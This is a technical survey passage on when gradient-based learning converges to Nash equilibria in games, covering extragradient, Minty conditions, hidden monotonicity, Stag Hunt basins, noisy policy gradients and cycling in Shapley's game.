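The extragradient method, which Korpelevich introduced in 1976, uses a trial step so that each player takes into account how the other is about to change. The players compute a trial point x̃ = x + βv(x), evaluate the gradient there, and apply it from the original point to get x⁺ = x + βv(x̃). From (0.6, 0.5), the trial point is (0.6, 0.46), where the gradient is (−0.16, −0.4). The players move to (0.584, 0.46), which is closer to the equilibrium.

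The optimistic method achieves a similar effect by reusing the previous gradient. Its update is x_{k+1} = x_k + β(2v(x_k) − v(x_{k−1})), which extrapolates the latest change in the gradient and needs only one new gradient per step.

| Method, with β = 0.1 from (0.6, 0.5) | New gradients per step | Distance to (1/2, 1/2) after 22 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1 | 0.51 |
| Extragradient | 2 | 0.020 |
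| Optimistic | 1 | 0.011 |

The repair works in every monotone game whose gradients change by at most L times the distance between profiles. When the boundary plays no role, the inequality ⟨v(x̃), x̃ − x*⟩ ≤ 0 gives

‖x⁺ − x*‖² ≤ ‖x − x*‖² − β²(1 − β²L²)‖v(x)‖².

For β < 1/L, every step therefore reduces the distance until the gradient is zero. Summing over K steps shows that the smallest ‖v‖² among them falls as 1/K, so each additional decimal digit of accuracy in v takes about 100 times as many steps. The equilibrium need not be unique.

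Another approach is to change the game slightly by subtracting a small quadratic penalty from each player's payoff, equal to τ/2 times the squared norm of the player's strategy. This makes a monotone game strongly monotone but also moves its equilibrium. Yardim, Cayci and He (2025) use this penalty in *A Variational Inequality Approach to Independent Learning in Static Mean-Field Games*, for N players who learn without observing one another. When each player sees noisy payoffs for all actions, the authors bound the expected exploitability after T rounds by a term of order τ^(−2)/√T + τ^(−1)/√N + τ. Ignoring constants, with 10,000 players the last two terms are equal at τ = 0.1, and the first falls to the same size after a million rounds.

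### A pull towards one point

Monotonicity compares every pair of profiles, but the proofs above use only comparisons with x*. Global variational stability keeps just those:

⟨v(x), x − x*⟩ < 0 for every x other than x*.

An equilibrium x* is globally variationally stable if, at every other point, the players' joint payoff gradient points towards x*, in the sense of having a positive component in that direction. No second equilibrium y can exist, because the gradient at an equilibrium cannot point towards another feasible point. Plain gradient learning converges to x*, even with noise, if the steps shrink fast enough to keep the total overshoot finite but slowly enough to keep moving the players towards x*.

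The condition can hold even when monotonicity fails. For example, suppose a single player has payoff u(x) = −log(1 + x²). The gradient v(x) = −2x/(1 + x²) always points towards 0, so learning with β < 1 converges from everywhere. But the payoff curves upwards wherever |x| > 1, which violates monotonicity. For instance, v(1) = −1 and v(3) = −0.6, so ⟨v(3) − v(1), 3 − 1⟩ = 0.8 > 0.

The guarantee gives no uniform rate of convergence. The slope shrinks far from 0, so the time needed to reach x = 1 grows with the square of the starting distance. With β = 0.1, learning takes about 260 steps from x = 10 and about 25,000 from x = 100. In a strongly monotone game, starting ten times as far away adds only a fixed number of steps.

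The Minty condition is weaker still, requiring only that some x* satisfies ⟨v(x), x − x*⟩ ≤ 0 for every x. Matching pennies meets it with equality everywhere. Such an x* is a Nash equilibrium even if payoffs are not concave, because with the other players at x*, player i's payoff never rises along a straight line away from x*_i. But other first-order stationary points may exist, and they may not be equilibria. For example, a payoff that is flat except for one narrow bump satisfies the condition at the top of the bump, but a learner on the flat part stays there because its gradient is zero.

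The extragradient proof uses only the Minty inequality, so it still applies, but the process may approach one of these other stationary points. *Tractable General Equilibrium* (2025) uses a variant of extragradient to compute market equilibria and proves that the distance to a Minty point falls at every step.

### Computing a solution under the Minty condition

*A Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Variational Inequalities under the Minty Condition* (Anagnostides, Farina and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm for which each extra digit of accuracy adds a fixed amount of computation instead of multiplying it by 100. Its running time is polynomial in the number of strategy dimensions d and in log(1/ε), where ε bounds the first-order gain that remains at the output. In a concave game, the output is an approximate Nash equilibrium.

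The method encloses all Minty points in an ellipsoid and stops if the centre is approximately stationary. Otherwise it takes a trial gradient step from the centre, evaluates v at the new point, and uses that gradient to cut away part of the ellipsoid that contains no Minty point. It then encloses the remainder in a smaller ellipsoid and repeats. The trial step plays a similar role to the one in extragradient. A cut based on the gradient at the centre could pass arbitrarily close to a Minty point, and since the Minty points may form a set with no volume, the ellipsoid could keep shrinking without ruling one out. The trial step leaves a margin around every Minty point, so the ellipsoid cannot shrink below a known volume. Anagnostides and colleagues give an example in which the ordinary ellipsoid method fails.

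This method computes a solution but does not model independent learning, because one procedure chooses where to evaluate every player's gradient. The bound on the number of cuts also grows roughly with d², and for d = 1,000 it exceeds 50 million. The result matters mainly because it shows that high accuracy does not inherently require a lot of computation in this class.

The class also includes games that are not monotone, once the players' payoffs are suitably weighted. Harmonic games, which model pure conflict, have a fully mixed profile x* such that, from any starting profile, the weighted gains players would get by individually switching to their parts of x* sum to zero. Anagnostides and colleagues derive the first polynomial-time algorithm for finding approximate Nash equilibria in harmonic games with many players.

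### Weak Minty: a gradient that may point slightly away

The weak Minty condition, which Diakonikolas, Daskalakis and Jordan proposed in 2021, allows v(x) to point away from x* to a limited extent: ⟨v(x), x − x*⟩ ≤ ρ‖v(x)‖². *Next-Generation Iterative Algorithms for Large-Scale Min-Max Optimization* (2025) analyses an optimistic-type method with a long trial step and a short update. If ρ < 1/(2L) and the number of gradient samples per step grows with K, the smallest expected ‖v‖² over K steps falls as 1/K. The limit on ρ cannot be improved, even without noise.

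Learning can converge globally here to a first-order stationary point that is not even a local equilibrium. Take u1 = x²/2 + 3xy and u2 = y²/2 − 3xy, with unbounded strategies. Then v = (x + 3y, y − 3x), which rotates and pushes outwards, with ρ = 0.1, below 1/(2L) ≈ 0.16. Extragradient with a trial step of 0.25 and an update of 0.01 brings the players about 0.9% closer to (0, 0) at each step, from any start. But when y = 0, player 1 earns x²/2, so x = 0 is its worst choice, and the same holds for player 2 when x = 0.

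*Extragradient Method for (L_0, L_1)-Lipschitz Root-finding Problems* (2025) allows the rate at which v changes to grow with the size of v. Under the weak Minty condition, its proof then holds only for starting points close enough to the solution, so the guarantee is local.

### Hidden monotonicity

When neural networks choose the strategies, a game may be monotone in the strategies but not in the weights. Sakos, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting hidden structures in non-convex games for convergence to Nash equilibrium*, call such games hidden monotone. Each player controls parameters θ_i, which a smooth map turns into a strategy x_i, and payoffs depend on the parameters only through the strategies.

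Their method rescales each player's gradient to undo the distortion the map causes. Suppose a player sets p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), and let s be the slope of p with respect to θ. By the chain rule, the gradient in θ is s times the gradient in p, and a small change in θ changes p by about s times as much. Dividing the gradient in θ by s² therefore makes p move, to first order, as if the player had adjusted p directly. With many parameters, a matrix built from the derivatives of the map replaces 1/s².

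If the hidden game is strongly monotone, the error in the strategies shrinks by a constant factor per step with exact gradients and at rate 1/t with noisy ones. If the game is only monotone, the guarantee covers only averaged strategies, and finding parameters that produce the average may be infeasible. In one test, 30 players each used a five-parameter network to choose how often to visit a crowded bar. Over 100 random starts, the rescaled method converged exponentially fast, while ordinary gradient descent did not reach the equilibrium. *Solving Hidden Monotone Variational Inequalities with Surrogate Losses* (2024) obtains fast convergence with a different method, which allows any optimiser that makes enough progress on a substitute loss.

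The rates of Sakos and colleagues require the derivatives of the map to stay above a positive bound for all parameters. The slope s above equals p(1 − p), which goes to zero as p approaches 0 or 1. For mixed strategies, the rates therefore hold only while the parameters keep p away from 0 and 1.

| Condition | What learning can reach | Method | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong monotonicity | The only equilibrium | Plain gradient | Constant factor per step; 1/k with noise |
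| Co-coercivity | One of possibly many equilibria | Plain gradient | With noise, log(t)/t^(1/3) for ‖v‖² |
| Monotonicity | One of possibly many equilibria | Extragradient or optimistic | 1/K for the smallest ‖v‖² |
| Variational stability | The only equilibrium | Plain gradient, shrinking steps | No general rate |
| Minty | A first-order stationary point | Extragradient; ellipsoid with trial steps | 1/K; polynomial in log(1/ε) |
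| Weak Minty, ρ < 1/(2L) | A first-order stationary point | Long trial step, short update | 1/K for the smallest ‖v‖² |
| Hidden strong monotonicity | The only equilibrium strategies | Rescaled gradient | Constant factor per step; 1/t with noise |

### Can anyone check these conditions?

A quadratic game, where v(x) = Mx + c, is monotone exactly when M + Mᵀ has no positive eigenvalue. *Learning Parametric Monotone Games* (2026) points out that the largest singular value of M gives L. Sometimes the model's structure guarantees monotonicity. The large-population game of Yardim and colleagues, for example, is monotone if the payoff of each road or server depends only on its own load and falls as that load grows. Weakly monotone mean-field games extend this to populations that move between states. *Convergence and Connectivity* (2025) likewise proves strict monotonicity for a class of network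 games.

*Learning monotone game-theoretic linear MPC* (2026) fits a quadratic game to the observed moves of several agents and restricts the fit to strongly monotone games, so the predicted equilibrium is unique. This uniqueness applies only to the fitted model, and the game the agents actually play may have several equilibria.

The Minty condition is much harder to check, because the inequality has to hold at every profile and x* is unknown. Anagnostides and colleagues show that a linear program can check it for a finite game written out as a payoff table. With two actions per player, the table covers 1,024 joint actions for 10 players and over a billion for 30. For games with a compact description, they prove that checking the condition is coNP-complete, so an efficient general test is unlikely to exist. Even when a Minty point exists, finding it can take exponentially many gradient evaluations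 in d.

A short proof that a game has no Minty point can consist of a probability distribution over profiles under which the players' expected gains from switching to fixed strategies sum to a negative number, whatever those strategies are. If a Minty point existed, switching to it could not produce a negative sum. In the Stag Hunt, suppose both hunters choose stag with probability 3/4 and both choose hare otherwise. A hunter who switches to any fixed mixture loses 0.75 on average, so the Stag Hunt has no Minty point.

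The same problem affects every finite game with two strict equilibria, meaning equilibria where each player has a single best reply. At a strict equilibrium y, ⟨v(y), z − y⟩ is negative for every other profile z, so any Minty point must equal y. It cannot equal two different equilibria, so no Minty point exists. The weak Minty condition, as Anagnostides and colleagues define it for bounded strategy sets, does not help, because the violation it permits is zero at an equilibrium.

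Authors often assume one of these conditions because their proofs require it and because, in reinforcement learning, payoffs are known only through samples. Etesami (2026), in *Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains*, studies players who each control their own random process and affect one another only through rewards. For arbitrary rewards, the average gain a player could have made by switching to a fixed policy falls roughly as 1/√T. The record of play therefore approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, a distribution over joint policies from which no player gains by committing to a fixed policy in advance. To prove that the policies actually played converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium, Etesami assumes global variational stability. Etesami then describes applications to energy storage, wireless transmission and robot coverage, but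 does not check the assumption in any of them.

The assumption's inequality implies that x*_i is player i's only best reply when all other players are at x*. Each player's payoff in this model is linear in its own long-run frequencies of states and actions, so the assumption excludes any equilibrium at which a player is indifferent between policies, as in matching pennies. It also excludes simple coverage problems. Suppose two identical robots can each watch one of two sites, and both earn 1 if they watch different sites and 0 otherwise. Either assignment of robots to sites is a strict equilibrium, so variational stability fails. Energy storage seems more likely to satisfy the assumption, because a price that rises with total demand also makes the two-firm market monotone, but this still needs a proof.

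## Convergence from nearby starting points

A finite game with two strict equilibria has no Minty point, so the global theorems that need one do not apply. Learning can still converge to either equilibrium if it starts close enough. Near a stable equilibrium, the gradient moves the players towards it, but noise in the gradient estimates can push them away. A proof of local convergence must therefore also show that the players stay nearby long enough for the gradient's effect to outweigh the noise. In the Stag Hunt, one can work out exactly which starting points are close enough.

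### The Stag Hunt in full

With exact gradients and very small steps, p1 changes at the rate 4p2 − 3 and p2 at the rate 4p1 − 3, except that neither can leave the interval from 0 to 1. Let s = p1 + p2 − 1.5 and d = p1 − p2. Adding and subtracting the two rates shows that s changes at the rate 4s and d at the rate −4d. Away from the edges of the square,

s(t) = s(0)·e^(4t) and d(t) = d(0)·e^(−4t).

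The hunters' probabilities p1 and p2 move closer together, while their sum moves away from 1.5 ever faster. The mixed equilibrium (3/4, 3/4) is therefore a saddle. The matrix of derivatives of v has eigenvalue 4 in the direction (1, 1), along which learning moves away from the equilibrium, and −4 in the direction (1, −1), along which it moves toward it. Learning converges to the saddle only from starting points on the line p1 + p2 = 1.5.

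Above that line both hunters end at stag, and below it both end at hare. This still holds when a probability reaches 0 or 1. A probability stays at 1 only if the other hunter's is above 3/4, which puts the sum above 1.5, and it stays at 0 only if the other's is below 3/4, which puts the sum below 1.5.

The basin of attraction of stag is a triangle with corners (1, 1), (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1). Its area is 1/8, so only 12.5% of uniformly random starts reach the better equilibrium. Starts on opposite sides of the triangle's long edge reach different equilibria, even when they are close together. From (0.9, 0.65) the hunters end at stag, and from (0.9, 0.55) they end at hare, although in both cases the first hunter begins by moving towards hare and the second towards stag.

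### How much of the basin the inequality certifies

In most games nobody can solve the learning process like this, and a local theorem has only the stability inequality, ⟨v(x), x − x*⟩ < 0, to work with. Let a = 1 − p1 and b = 1 − p2 be the two hunters' distances from stag. Then

⟨v(x), x − x*⟩ = 8ab − (a + b).

This quantity is negative on 31% of the square, an area that contains the whole basin and is about two and a half times as large. At (1, 0.3), for example, it equals −0.7, so learning moves closer to stag at first. But the first hunter's probability is falling faster than the second's is rising, and since the two probabilities sum to only 1.3, both hunters end at hare.

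A disc around the equilibrium x* avoids this problem, because if the inequality holds throughout the disc, the distance to x* keeps shrinking and the learning process cannot leave the disc. The largest such disc around stag has radius √2/4, about 0.354, and touches the mixed equilibrium. The quarter of the disc inside the square covers π/32, or 9.8%, of the square's area, compared with 12.5% for the true basin. Around hare, the largest such disc covers about 85% of the square, compared with 87.5% for the true basin.

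*Agentic Markets* (2025), a survey of learning agents in markets, gives the general rule, which uses a Lyapunov function. This is a function that is zero at x*, positive elsewhere, and decreasing along the path of learning near x*. The squared distance to x* is the simplest example. If the set of points where the function is at most c is bounded, and the function decreases everywhere in that set except at x*, then the whole set lies inside the basin. A function whose level sets fit the basin better than the discs given by squared distance would certify more of it, but finding one can be difficult.

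### Strict, second-order stationary and stable equilibria

Giannou and colleagues study policy gradient in general stochastic games, and their guarantees depend on how strongly the gradient pulls towards a Nash policy π*. They use three conditions:

- π* is strict if it is deterministic and ⟨v(π*), π − π*⟩ < 0 for every other policy π, so every deviation loses to first order.
- π* is second-order stationary if, for some μ > 0, ⟨v(π), π − π*⟩ ≤ −μ‖π − π*‖² for all π near π*.
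- π* is stable if ⟨v(π), π − π*⟩ < 0 for all other π near π*.

Each condition implies the next, and all three imply Nash:

strict ⇒ second-order stationary ⇒ stable ⇒ Nash.

Near a strict policy, the pull toward it is at least proportional to the distance. Second-order stationarity requires only a pull at least proportional to the squared distance, which is smaller when the distance is below 1.

Giannou and colleagues define the second condition by requiring the matrix of derivatives of v at π* to be negative in every allowed direction, and they derive the inequality above from that. The stag corner is strict but fails this requirement, because the matrix there gives 8ab, which is positive whenever both hunters deviate. The chain holds if the condition is defined by the inequality itself, as it is in Shcherbinin and colleagues.

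A Nash equilibrium need not be stable. For example, the mixed equilibrium of the Stag Hunt is not. In continuous games, a second-order stationary point need not be strict, and a stable point need not be second-order stationary. For a single player, the point 0 is an example of the first with payoff −x² and of the second with payoff −x⁴.

For tabular policies, however, the converses of the first two implications also hold. Giannou and colleagues knew of no second-order stationary Nash policy that was not strict, but they had no proof that none exists. The advantage identities behind gradient dominance give such a proof. Suppose that at a Nash policy π*, player i has in some state another action as good as the one it plays, or already mixes two actions. If the other players keep their policies, every mixture of the equally good actions gives player i the same value. That value stays constant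 as player i moves from π* towards another such mixture, so ⟨v(π), π − π*⟩ is zero at policies arbitrarily close to π*, and π* is not stable.

Every stable Nash policy is therefore strict, and these local theorems do not cover any equilibrium in which a player randomises.

*The impact of uncertainty on regularized learning in games* (2025) reaches the same boundary for finite games in which players add up the payoffs of each action over time and play a smoothed best reply to the totals. When the payoffs are noisy, an equilibrium attracts nearby play with probability as close to 1 as desired if and only if it is strict, and play can converge only to a pure Nash equilibrium.

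### What noise can do

Players who know only their own rewards can estimate their gradients with the Reinforce method. After each episode, a player multiplies its total reward by the gradient of the log-probability of the actions it took. The estimate is right on average but can be far off in a single episode.

Suppose both hunters play stag with probability 0.9, so each hunter's true gradient is 4 × 0.9 − 3 = 0.6. If both draw stag, each hunter's estimate of the gradient is 4/0.9, or about 4.4. A hunter who draws stag while the other draws hare gets an estimate of 0. A hunter who draws hare, which happens with probability 0.1, gets an estimate of −3/0.1 = −30. With a step size of 0.02, one draw of hare moves that hunter from 0.9 to 0.3. If the other hunter drew stag, it stays at 0.9, and the pair is now at (0.3, 0.9), in the basin of attraction of the hare equilibrium. With a step size of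 0.001, the same draw moves the hunter only to 0.87.

Estimates become more extreme as an action becomes rarer. Giannou and colleagues therefore have each player choose a uniformly random action with small probability ε. This introduces a bias of order ε but keeps the variance of the estimates below a constant multiple of 1/ε.

The step size also shrinks over time. It is γ/(n + m)^p in episode n, with 1/2 < p ≤ 1. As under global variational stability, the steps sum to infinity but their squares have a finite sum, which limits the total effect of the noise. When γ = 1 and p = 1, the squares sum to about 1/m, so the accumulated noise is typically about 0.3 times the noise in a single estimate for m = 10 and 0.03 times for m = 1,000.

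### What the theorem promises

In their first theorem, Giannou and colleagues prove that every stable Nash policy π* has a neighbourhood U such that, for every δ > 0, policy gradient started anywhere in U converges to π* with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that γ is small enough, or m large enough, for that δ. With exact gradients or unbiased estimates of bounded variance, this holds for any p above 1/2. With Reinforce, p must exceed 2/3, and the exploration probability must fall at a suitable rate.

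The neighbourhood U does not depend on δ, so a learner who wants more certainty needs smaller steps but does not have to start closer. The step size does depend on δ, so the theorem does not give a schedule that works with probability 1. Shcherbinin and colleagues restate the result as almost sure convergence from the attraction region, which is stronger than what the theorem gives when gradients are noisy. The probability is over the noise, and the guarantee holds for each starting point in U separately.

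The proof follows D_n, half the squared distance to π* in episode n. It adds noise and bias to the pull and overshoot of the global proofs:

D_{n+1} ≤ D_n + γ_n⟨v(π_n), π_n − π*⟩ + noise + bias + overshoot,

where the noise term averages zero.

1. Choose a ball around π* in which the stability inequality holds. As long as play stays in the ball, the pull term is negative and can be dropped from the bound, so D_n can exceed its starting value only by the accumulated errors.
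2. Choose a number a so small that D = 2a + √a still lies inside the ball, and let U be the policies with D ≤ a.
3. Let M be the accumulated noise and S the accumulated bias and overshoot. As long as M² + S is at most a, D is at most a + √a + a, and play remains in the ball.
4. The probability that M² + S ever exceeds a is at most C/a, where C tends to zero as γ falls or m grows. Since a is already fixed, suitable steps bring this probability below δ.
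5. If play stays in the ball without approaching π*, the pull stays above some positive amount. The steps add up to infinity, so D would eventually become negative, which is impossible. D therefore comes arbitrarily close to zero, and because the remaining errors have a finite sum, it also converges, so its limit is zero.

In the Stag Hunt, D has to stay below 1/16 for play to remain in the certified disc around stag. This gives a ≈ 0.003, so U contains only starts within about 0.08 of the corner, or 0.5% of the square. The proof is not optimized to make U large. A more careful count of the errors would allow starts almost anywhere in the disc if the steps were small enough.

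### How fast, and when learning arrives exactly

Stability alone does not guarantee a rate of convergence, because the pull toward π* can be arbitrarily weak near it. For a second-order stationary π*, Giannou and colleagues bound the expected squared distance to π* on the event that play never leaves the neighbourhood.

| Gradient information | Squared distance after n episodes |
|---|---|
| Exact, constant step | Shrinks by a constant factor per episode |
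| Unbiased estimates with bounded variance | O(1/n) |
| Reinforce with exploration | O(1/√n) |

The Reinforce rate is for the squared distance, so the distance itself falls as n^(−1/4), and getting ten times closer can take 10,000 times as many episodes. The two noisy rates also require p = 1 and a γ large enough relative to the strength μ of the pull. If μγ is only 0.05, the bound on the squared distance falls as n^(−0.1), and reducing it tenfold takes ten billion times as many episodes. A learner who doesn't know μ cannot tell in advance which case applies. Making γ small to control the noise can therefore make convergence much slower, and increasing m is safer.

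Learning can reach a strict policy exactly after finitely many episodes. This result requires a different update, called lazy projection. Each player adds up its gradient steps without moving the total back into the allowed set, and plays the allowed policy nearest to that total. Suppose a hunter plays stag with probability 1 and receives a gradient estimate of −10 with a step size of 0.1. Under ordinary projection, the probability drops from 1 to 0. Under lazy projection, if the total has already reached 3, it drops to 2, and the nearest allowed probability is still 1. Near stag, the true gradients keep raising the total, so eventually the noise no longer changes what the hunter plays.

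The guarantee again holds with probability at least 1 − δ when the steps are small enough, here for starting totals in an open set. The bound on the number of episodes grows as the payoff gap c between equilibrium actions and the alternatives shrinks. With p = 3/4, halving c multiplies the bound by 16.

*Accelerated regularized learning in finite N-person games* (2024) extends local convergence at strict equilibria to an accelerated version of regularised learning. One of its theorems covers players who observe only the payoff of the action they took.

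### Why the guarantee stays local

Giannou and colleagues give two reasons why no theorem of this kind can hold from every start in every game. First, games can have several equilibria, and learning may also be drawn to cycles, so where it ends must depend on where it begins. Second, the players' estimates are noisy, so no matter how close to an equilibrium they start, an unlucky run of estimates may carry them out of its basin permanently. In games with enough global structure, such as potential games, basins of equilibria cover almost the whole space, so a learner that leaves one basin enters another. This ensures convergence to some equilibrium, but not necessarily the one nearby.

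The size of the neighbourhood is also rarely known. Calculating it requires knowing the equilibrium, which the learners are usually still looking for, and every player's gradients around it, which they can only sample. A worst-case bound is simple but usually tiny. If ⟨v(x*), x − x*⟩ ≤ −c‖x − x*‖ at a strict equilibrium, and v changes by at most L times the distance between profiles, then the stability inequality holds within distance c/L of the equilibrium. In the Stag Hunt, however, c = 1 and L = 4, so the bound is 0.25, not far below the true radius of 0.354.

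For stochastic games, Giannou and colleagues bound L by 3A/ζ³, where A is the total number of actions across all players and ζ is the smallest probability that an episode ends in any given round. With two players, two actions each and ζ = 0.01, the bound is 12 million. Even an equilibrium with c = 1 then has a guaranteed radius below 10⁻⁷.

The problem gets worse in higher dimensions, because a ball of fixed radius around a corner covers a smaller share of the space. The disc of radius 0.354 covered 9.8% of the square, but a ball of the same radius around a corner of a ten-dimensional cube covers less than one ten-millionth of the cube.

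### Certificates that use the payoffs

A certificate that uses the payoffs directly can guarantee convergence from starting points beyond a ball around the equilibrium. *Payoff-Based Certificates for Convergence to Pure Nash Equilibria under Replicator Dynamics* (Hirota, 2026) constructs one for two-player games. Under replicator dynamics, an action's probability grows at a rate proportional to its current probability times the amount by which its payoff exceeds the player's average. For each player, Hirota takes the logarithm of the ratio between the target action's probability and that of each alternative, and uses the payoffs to bound from below how fast the smallest of these log-ratios grows. The two players' bounds combine into one number, E. If E is positive, play converges to the target. This can happen even when one player starts far from the target, if the other starts close enough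 to compensate.

When each player has two actions and the game has two strict equilibria, the certificate finds the whole basin. In the Stag Hunt under replicator dynamics, if p1 is above 3/4 and p2 is below it, play goes to stag exactly when p1³(1 − p1) < p2³(1 − p2). The basin of stag covers 16.1% of the square, compared with 12.5% under gradient learning. From (0.95, 0.5), replicator dynamics ends at stag and gradient learning ends at hare, so the basin depends on the learning rule as well as the game.

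The certificate soon covers very little as the number of actions grows. Hirota drew 100 random games of each size, picked a strict equilibrium in each as the target, and tested 2,000 random starts per game.

| Actions per player | Starts that reach the target | Certified at the start | Certified by any of 16 variants | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92.3% | 92.3% | 92.3% | 0.0% |
| 3 | 83.2% | 47.5% | 55.4% | 8.0% |
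| 4 | 68.1% | 7.2% | 14.0% | 15.3% |
| 5 | 55.9% | 0.6% | 2.7% | 28.2% |
| 6 | 56.9% | 0.1% | 0.7% | 30.2% |

The undecided starts are those that the certificate does not cover and that had not come close to any pure equilibrium when the simulation stopped. Some may reach the target later, so the values in the second column may be too low for the larger games.

Even with six actions, more than half of the starting points lead to the target, so a tiny certified region does not imply a tiny basin. The certificate is more useful during learning, because every path that converges to the target eventually enters the certified region. With four to six actions, the typical path entered the region certified by the 16 variants in about 40% of the time it took to enter a simpler region in which neither player's lead can shrink.

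*Small-Gain Nash* (2025) changes how distance is measured, as Rosen's weights do. It gives each player a weight so that, on a bounded region, gradient learning brings any two nearby paths closer together in the weighted distance. The region then contains a single equilibrium, and learning approaches it at a known rate. The method estimates the curvature of the payoffs and the strength of the interactions from derivatives at sampled points, then optimises the weights. The paper tests it on non-monotone quadratic games and a tabular Markov game. The guarantee depends on the sampled points capturing the worst behaviour in the region.

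### When players learn at different speeds

So far all players have used the same step size. If player i's steps are r_i times as large, the equilibria stay the same but the paths to them change. With very small steps, the stability inequality still guarantees convergence from nearby starting points. The weighted squared distance to the equilibrium, Σ_i ‖x_i − x*_i‖²/r_i, changes at the rate 2⟨v(x), x − x*⟩, which is negative near x* for any positive r_i.

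Without the inequality, this protection can disappear. *Convergence Analysis of Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games*, by Chasnov, Ratliff and colleagues, uses a weaker notion of stability, which requires every eigenvalue of the matrix of derivatives of v at x* to have a negative real part. In its three-player example, the eigenvalues are −14.9 and −0.5 ± 6.0i, so learning spirals in toward x*. Slowing the third player's learning to a fifth of its original speed changes the eigenvalues to −6.7 and 0.2 ± 4.0i, and learning spirals out, even though x* is still a local Nash equilibrium.

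The three players react in a loop, the first to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first. At full speed the third player corrects its own errors six times as fast as the others, so it adds little delay to the loop. When the third player runs at a fifth of that speed, all three lag by similar amounts, and each correction arrives so late that it enlarges the next swing.

Different learning speeds can also change which equilibrium the players reach. In the Stag Hunt, if the first hunter learns four times as fast as the second, the boundary between the basins becomes p1 + 2p2 = 2.25, and the basin of stag grows from 12.5% to 14.1% of the square. From (0.4, 0.95) the hunters then end at stag, whereas at equal speeds they end at hare. As the first hunter's speed increases further, the basin's share approaches 25%, because the fast hunter adopts its best reply almost at once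 and the outcome then depends only on whether the slow hunter starts above 3/4.

Chasnov and colleagues study a game in which two players each choose an angle, and each prefers to be close to its own target and far from the other player. The game has two stable equilibria, and they compute numerically how the basins of attraction change shape with the players' learning rates.

Chasnov and colleagues prove that, when gradients are noisy and one player learns much faster than the other, the fast player's strategy tracks its best reply to the slow player's strategy. The proof assumes that the strategies stay bounded and that the fast player always has a single best reply, which attracts its strategy from any starting point. If that reply attracts only from nearby, the result holds only if the fast player stays within a region that depends on the slow player's strategy, a condition they note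 cannot be verified.

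## When learning cycles or settles at a non-equilibrium

The local theorems need an equilibrium that attracts nearby play, and some games have none. Learning in such games may cycle forever. In others, it settles at a point that is not even a local equilibrium. Neither can happen when a single learner climbs a smooth function in small steps. The difference lies in how the payoff gradient field v changes across strategy profiles.

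### Splitting the Jacobian

The Jacobian J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of v at x. If v were the gradient of one function, J would be that function's matrix of second derivatives, which is symmetric because the order of differentiation does not matter. When two players each choose one number, the off-diagonal entries of J are ∂²u1/∂x1∂x2 and ∂²u2/∂x1∂x2, which can differ because they come from different payoffs. Where they differ, joint gradient learning is not gradient ascent on any function. If J is symmetric everywhere, v is the gradient of a function and the game is a potential game. In the Stag Hunt, that function is 4p1p2 − 3p1 − 3p2.

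Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues (2019), in *Differentiable Game Mechanics*, split J into a symmetric and an antisymmetric part:

S = (J + Jᵀ)/2 and A = (J − Jᵀ)/2.

Let d = x − x* be a small deviation from an equilibrium with v(x*) = 0, so that v(x) is roughly Jd. With very small steps, half the squared distance to x* changes at the rate ⟨Jd, d⟩. This equals ⟨Sd, d⟩, because A is antisymmetric and so ⟨Ad, d⟩ = 0. At any moment, whether play moves closer to x* or farther away depends only on S, while A rotates play around x*. Monotonicity requires that S have no positive eigenvalue at any profile. Over time the rotation still matters, because it can carry play from directions where S pushes it outwards to directions where S pulls it inwards.

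| Game, at its interior equilibrium | Eigenvalues of S | Eigenvalues of A | Eigenvalues of J | Gradient learning nearby |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-firm market | −1, −3 | 0 | −1, −3 | Converges |
| Stag Hunt | 4, −4 | 0 | 4, −4 | Leaves, without turning |
| Matching pennies | 0 | ±4i | ±4i | Circles |
| Shapley's game | ±0.5 | ±0.87i | ±0.5 ± 0.87i | Spirals outwards |

Letcher and colleagues call a game Hamiltonian if S is zero everywhere. With very small steps, ‖v‖²/2 then stays constant along the path, much as energy does in mechanics, and the players' strategies circle. Matching pennies is Hamiltonian, but not every zero-sum game is. If player 1 receives −(x² + y²) and player 2 receives x² + y², the payoffs sum to zero, but J is diagonal, so the game is a potential game.

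The split applies to the Jacobian but generally not to the game. *On the Decomposition of Differential Game* (2024) points out that one cannot usually write v as the field of a potential game plus the field of a Hamiltonian game. A Jacobian that is antisymmetric everywhere has to be constant, so the game splits this way only if A is the same at every profile.

### Shapley's game

The last row of the table is a game that Lloyd Shapley published in 1964. Two players each choose 1, 2 or 3. The row player gets 1 if the numbers match. The column player gets 1 if its number is the next after the row player's, counting 1 as the next after 3. All other payoffs are zero. The only equilibrium is for both to choose at random with equal probabilities, which earns each of them 1/3 on average.

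Best replies in this game form a cycle. From (1, 1) the column player switches to 2, the row player follows, the column player moves on to 3, and after six moves they are back at (1, 1). Each player has two free probabilities, so J has four eigenvalues at the equilibrium. Two correspond to inward spirals and two to outward spirals, along which a small deviation grows about 38-fold per turn. Gradient learning that starts nearby therefore moves away, except from a set of starting points with zero volume, and it cannot converge elsewhere because no other profile is stationary.

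Shapley's own example used fictitious play, in which each player best-replies to the frequencies of the other's past actions. Play cycles round the loop in runs that lengthen by a roughly constant factor, so even the frequencies don't settle. Together the players earn 1 per round, against 2/3 at the equilibrium, because exactly one of them gets 1 in each of the six cells on the loop.

The four eigenvalues sum to zero because each payoff in a finite game is linear in the player's own probabilities, which makes the diagonal blocks of J zero. The real parts of the eigenvalues therefore cannot all be negative at an equilibrium where every player mixes all its actions.

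### Linear-quadratic games

Cycling also occurs in games whose stationary points are all equilibria. In a linear-quadratic game, several controllers steer one system, as two heating systems might in the same building. With two players, the state z changes according to

z(t + 1) = Mz(t) + B1u1(t) + B2u2(t).

Player i sets its control to u_i = −K_i z, where z is the state, and has a cost that is quadratic in z and in u_i. Its strategy is K_i, a list of numbers that policy gradient adjusts.

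Mazumdar, Ratliff and colleagues (2019) prove in *Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games* that every first-order stationary point that keeps the system stable is a global Nash equilibrium, provided the initial states vary in every direction. With the other players' controllers fixed, each player faces a one-player control problem, and earlier work had proved that every stationary point of that problem is optimal. The games are not concave, because the set of controllers that keep the system stable is not convex, but each player's own problem is still easy, as with gradient dominance in tabular Markov games.

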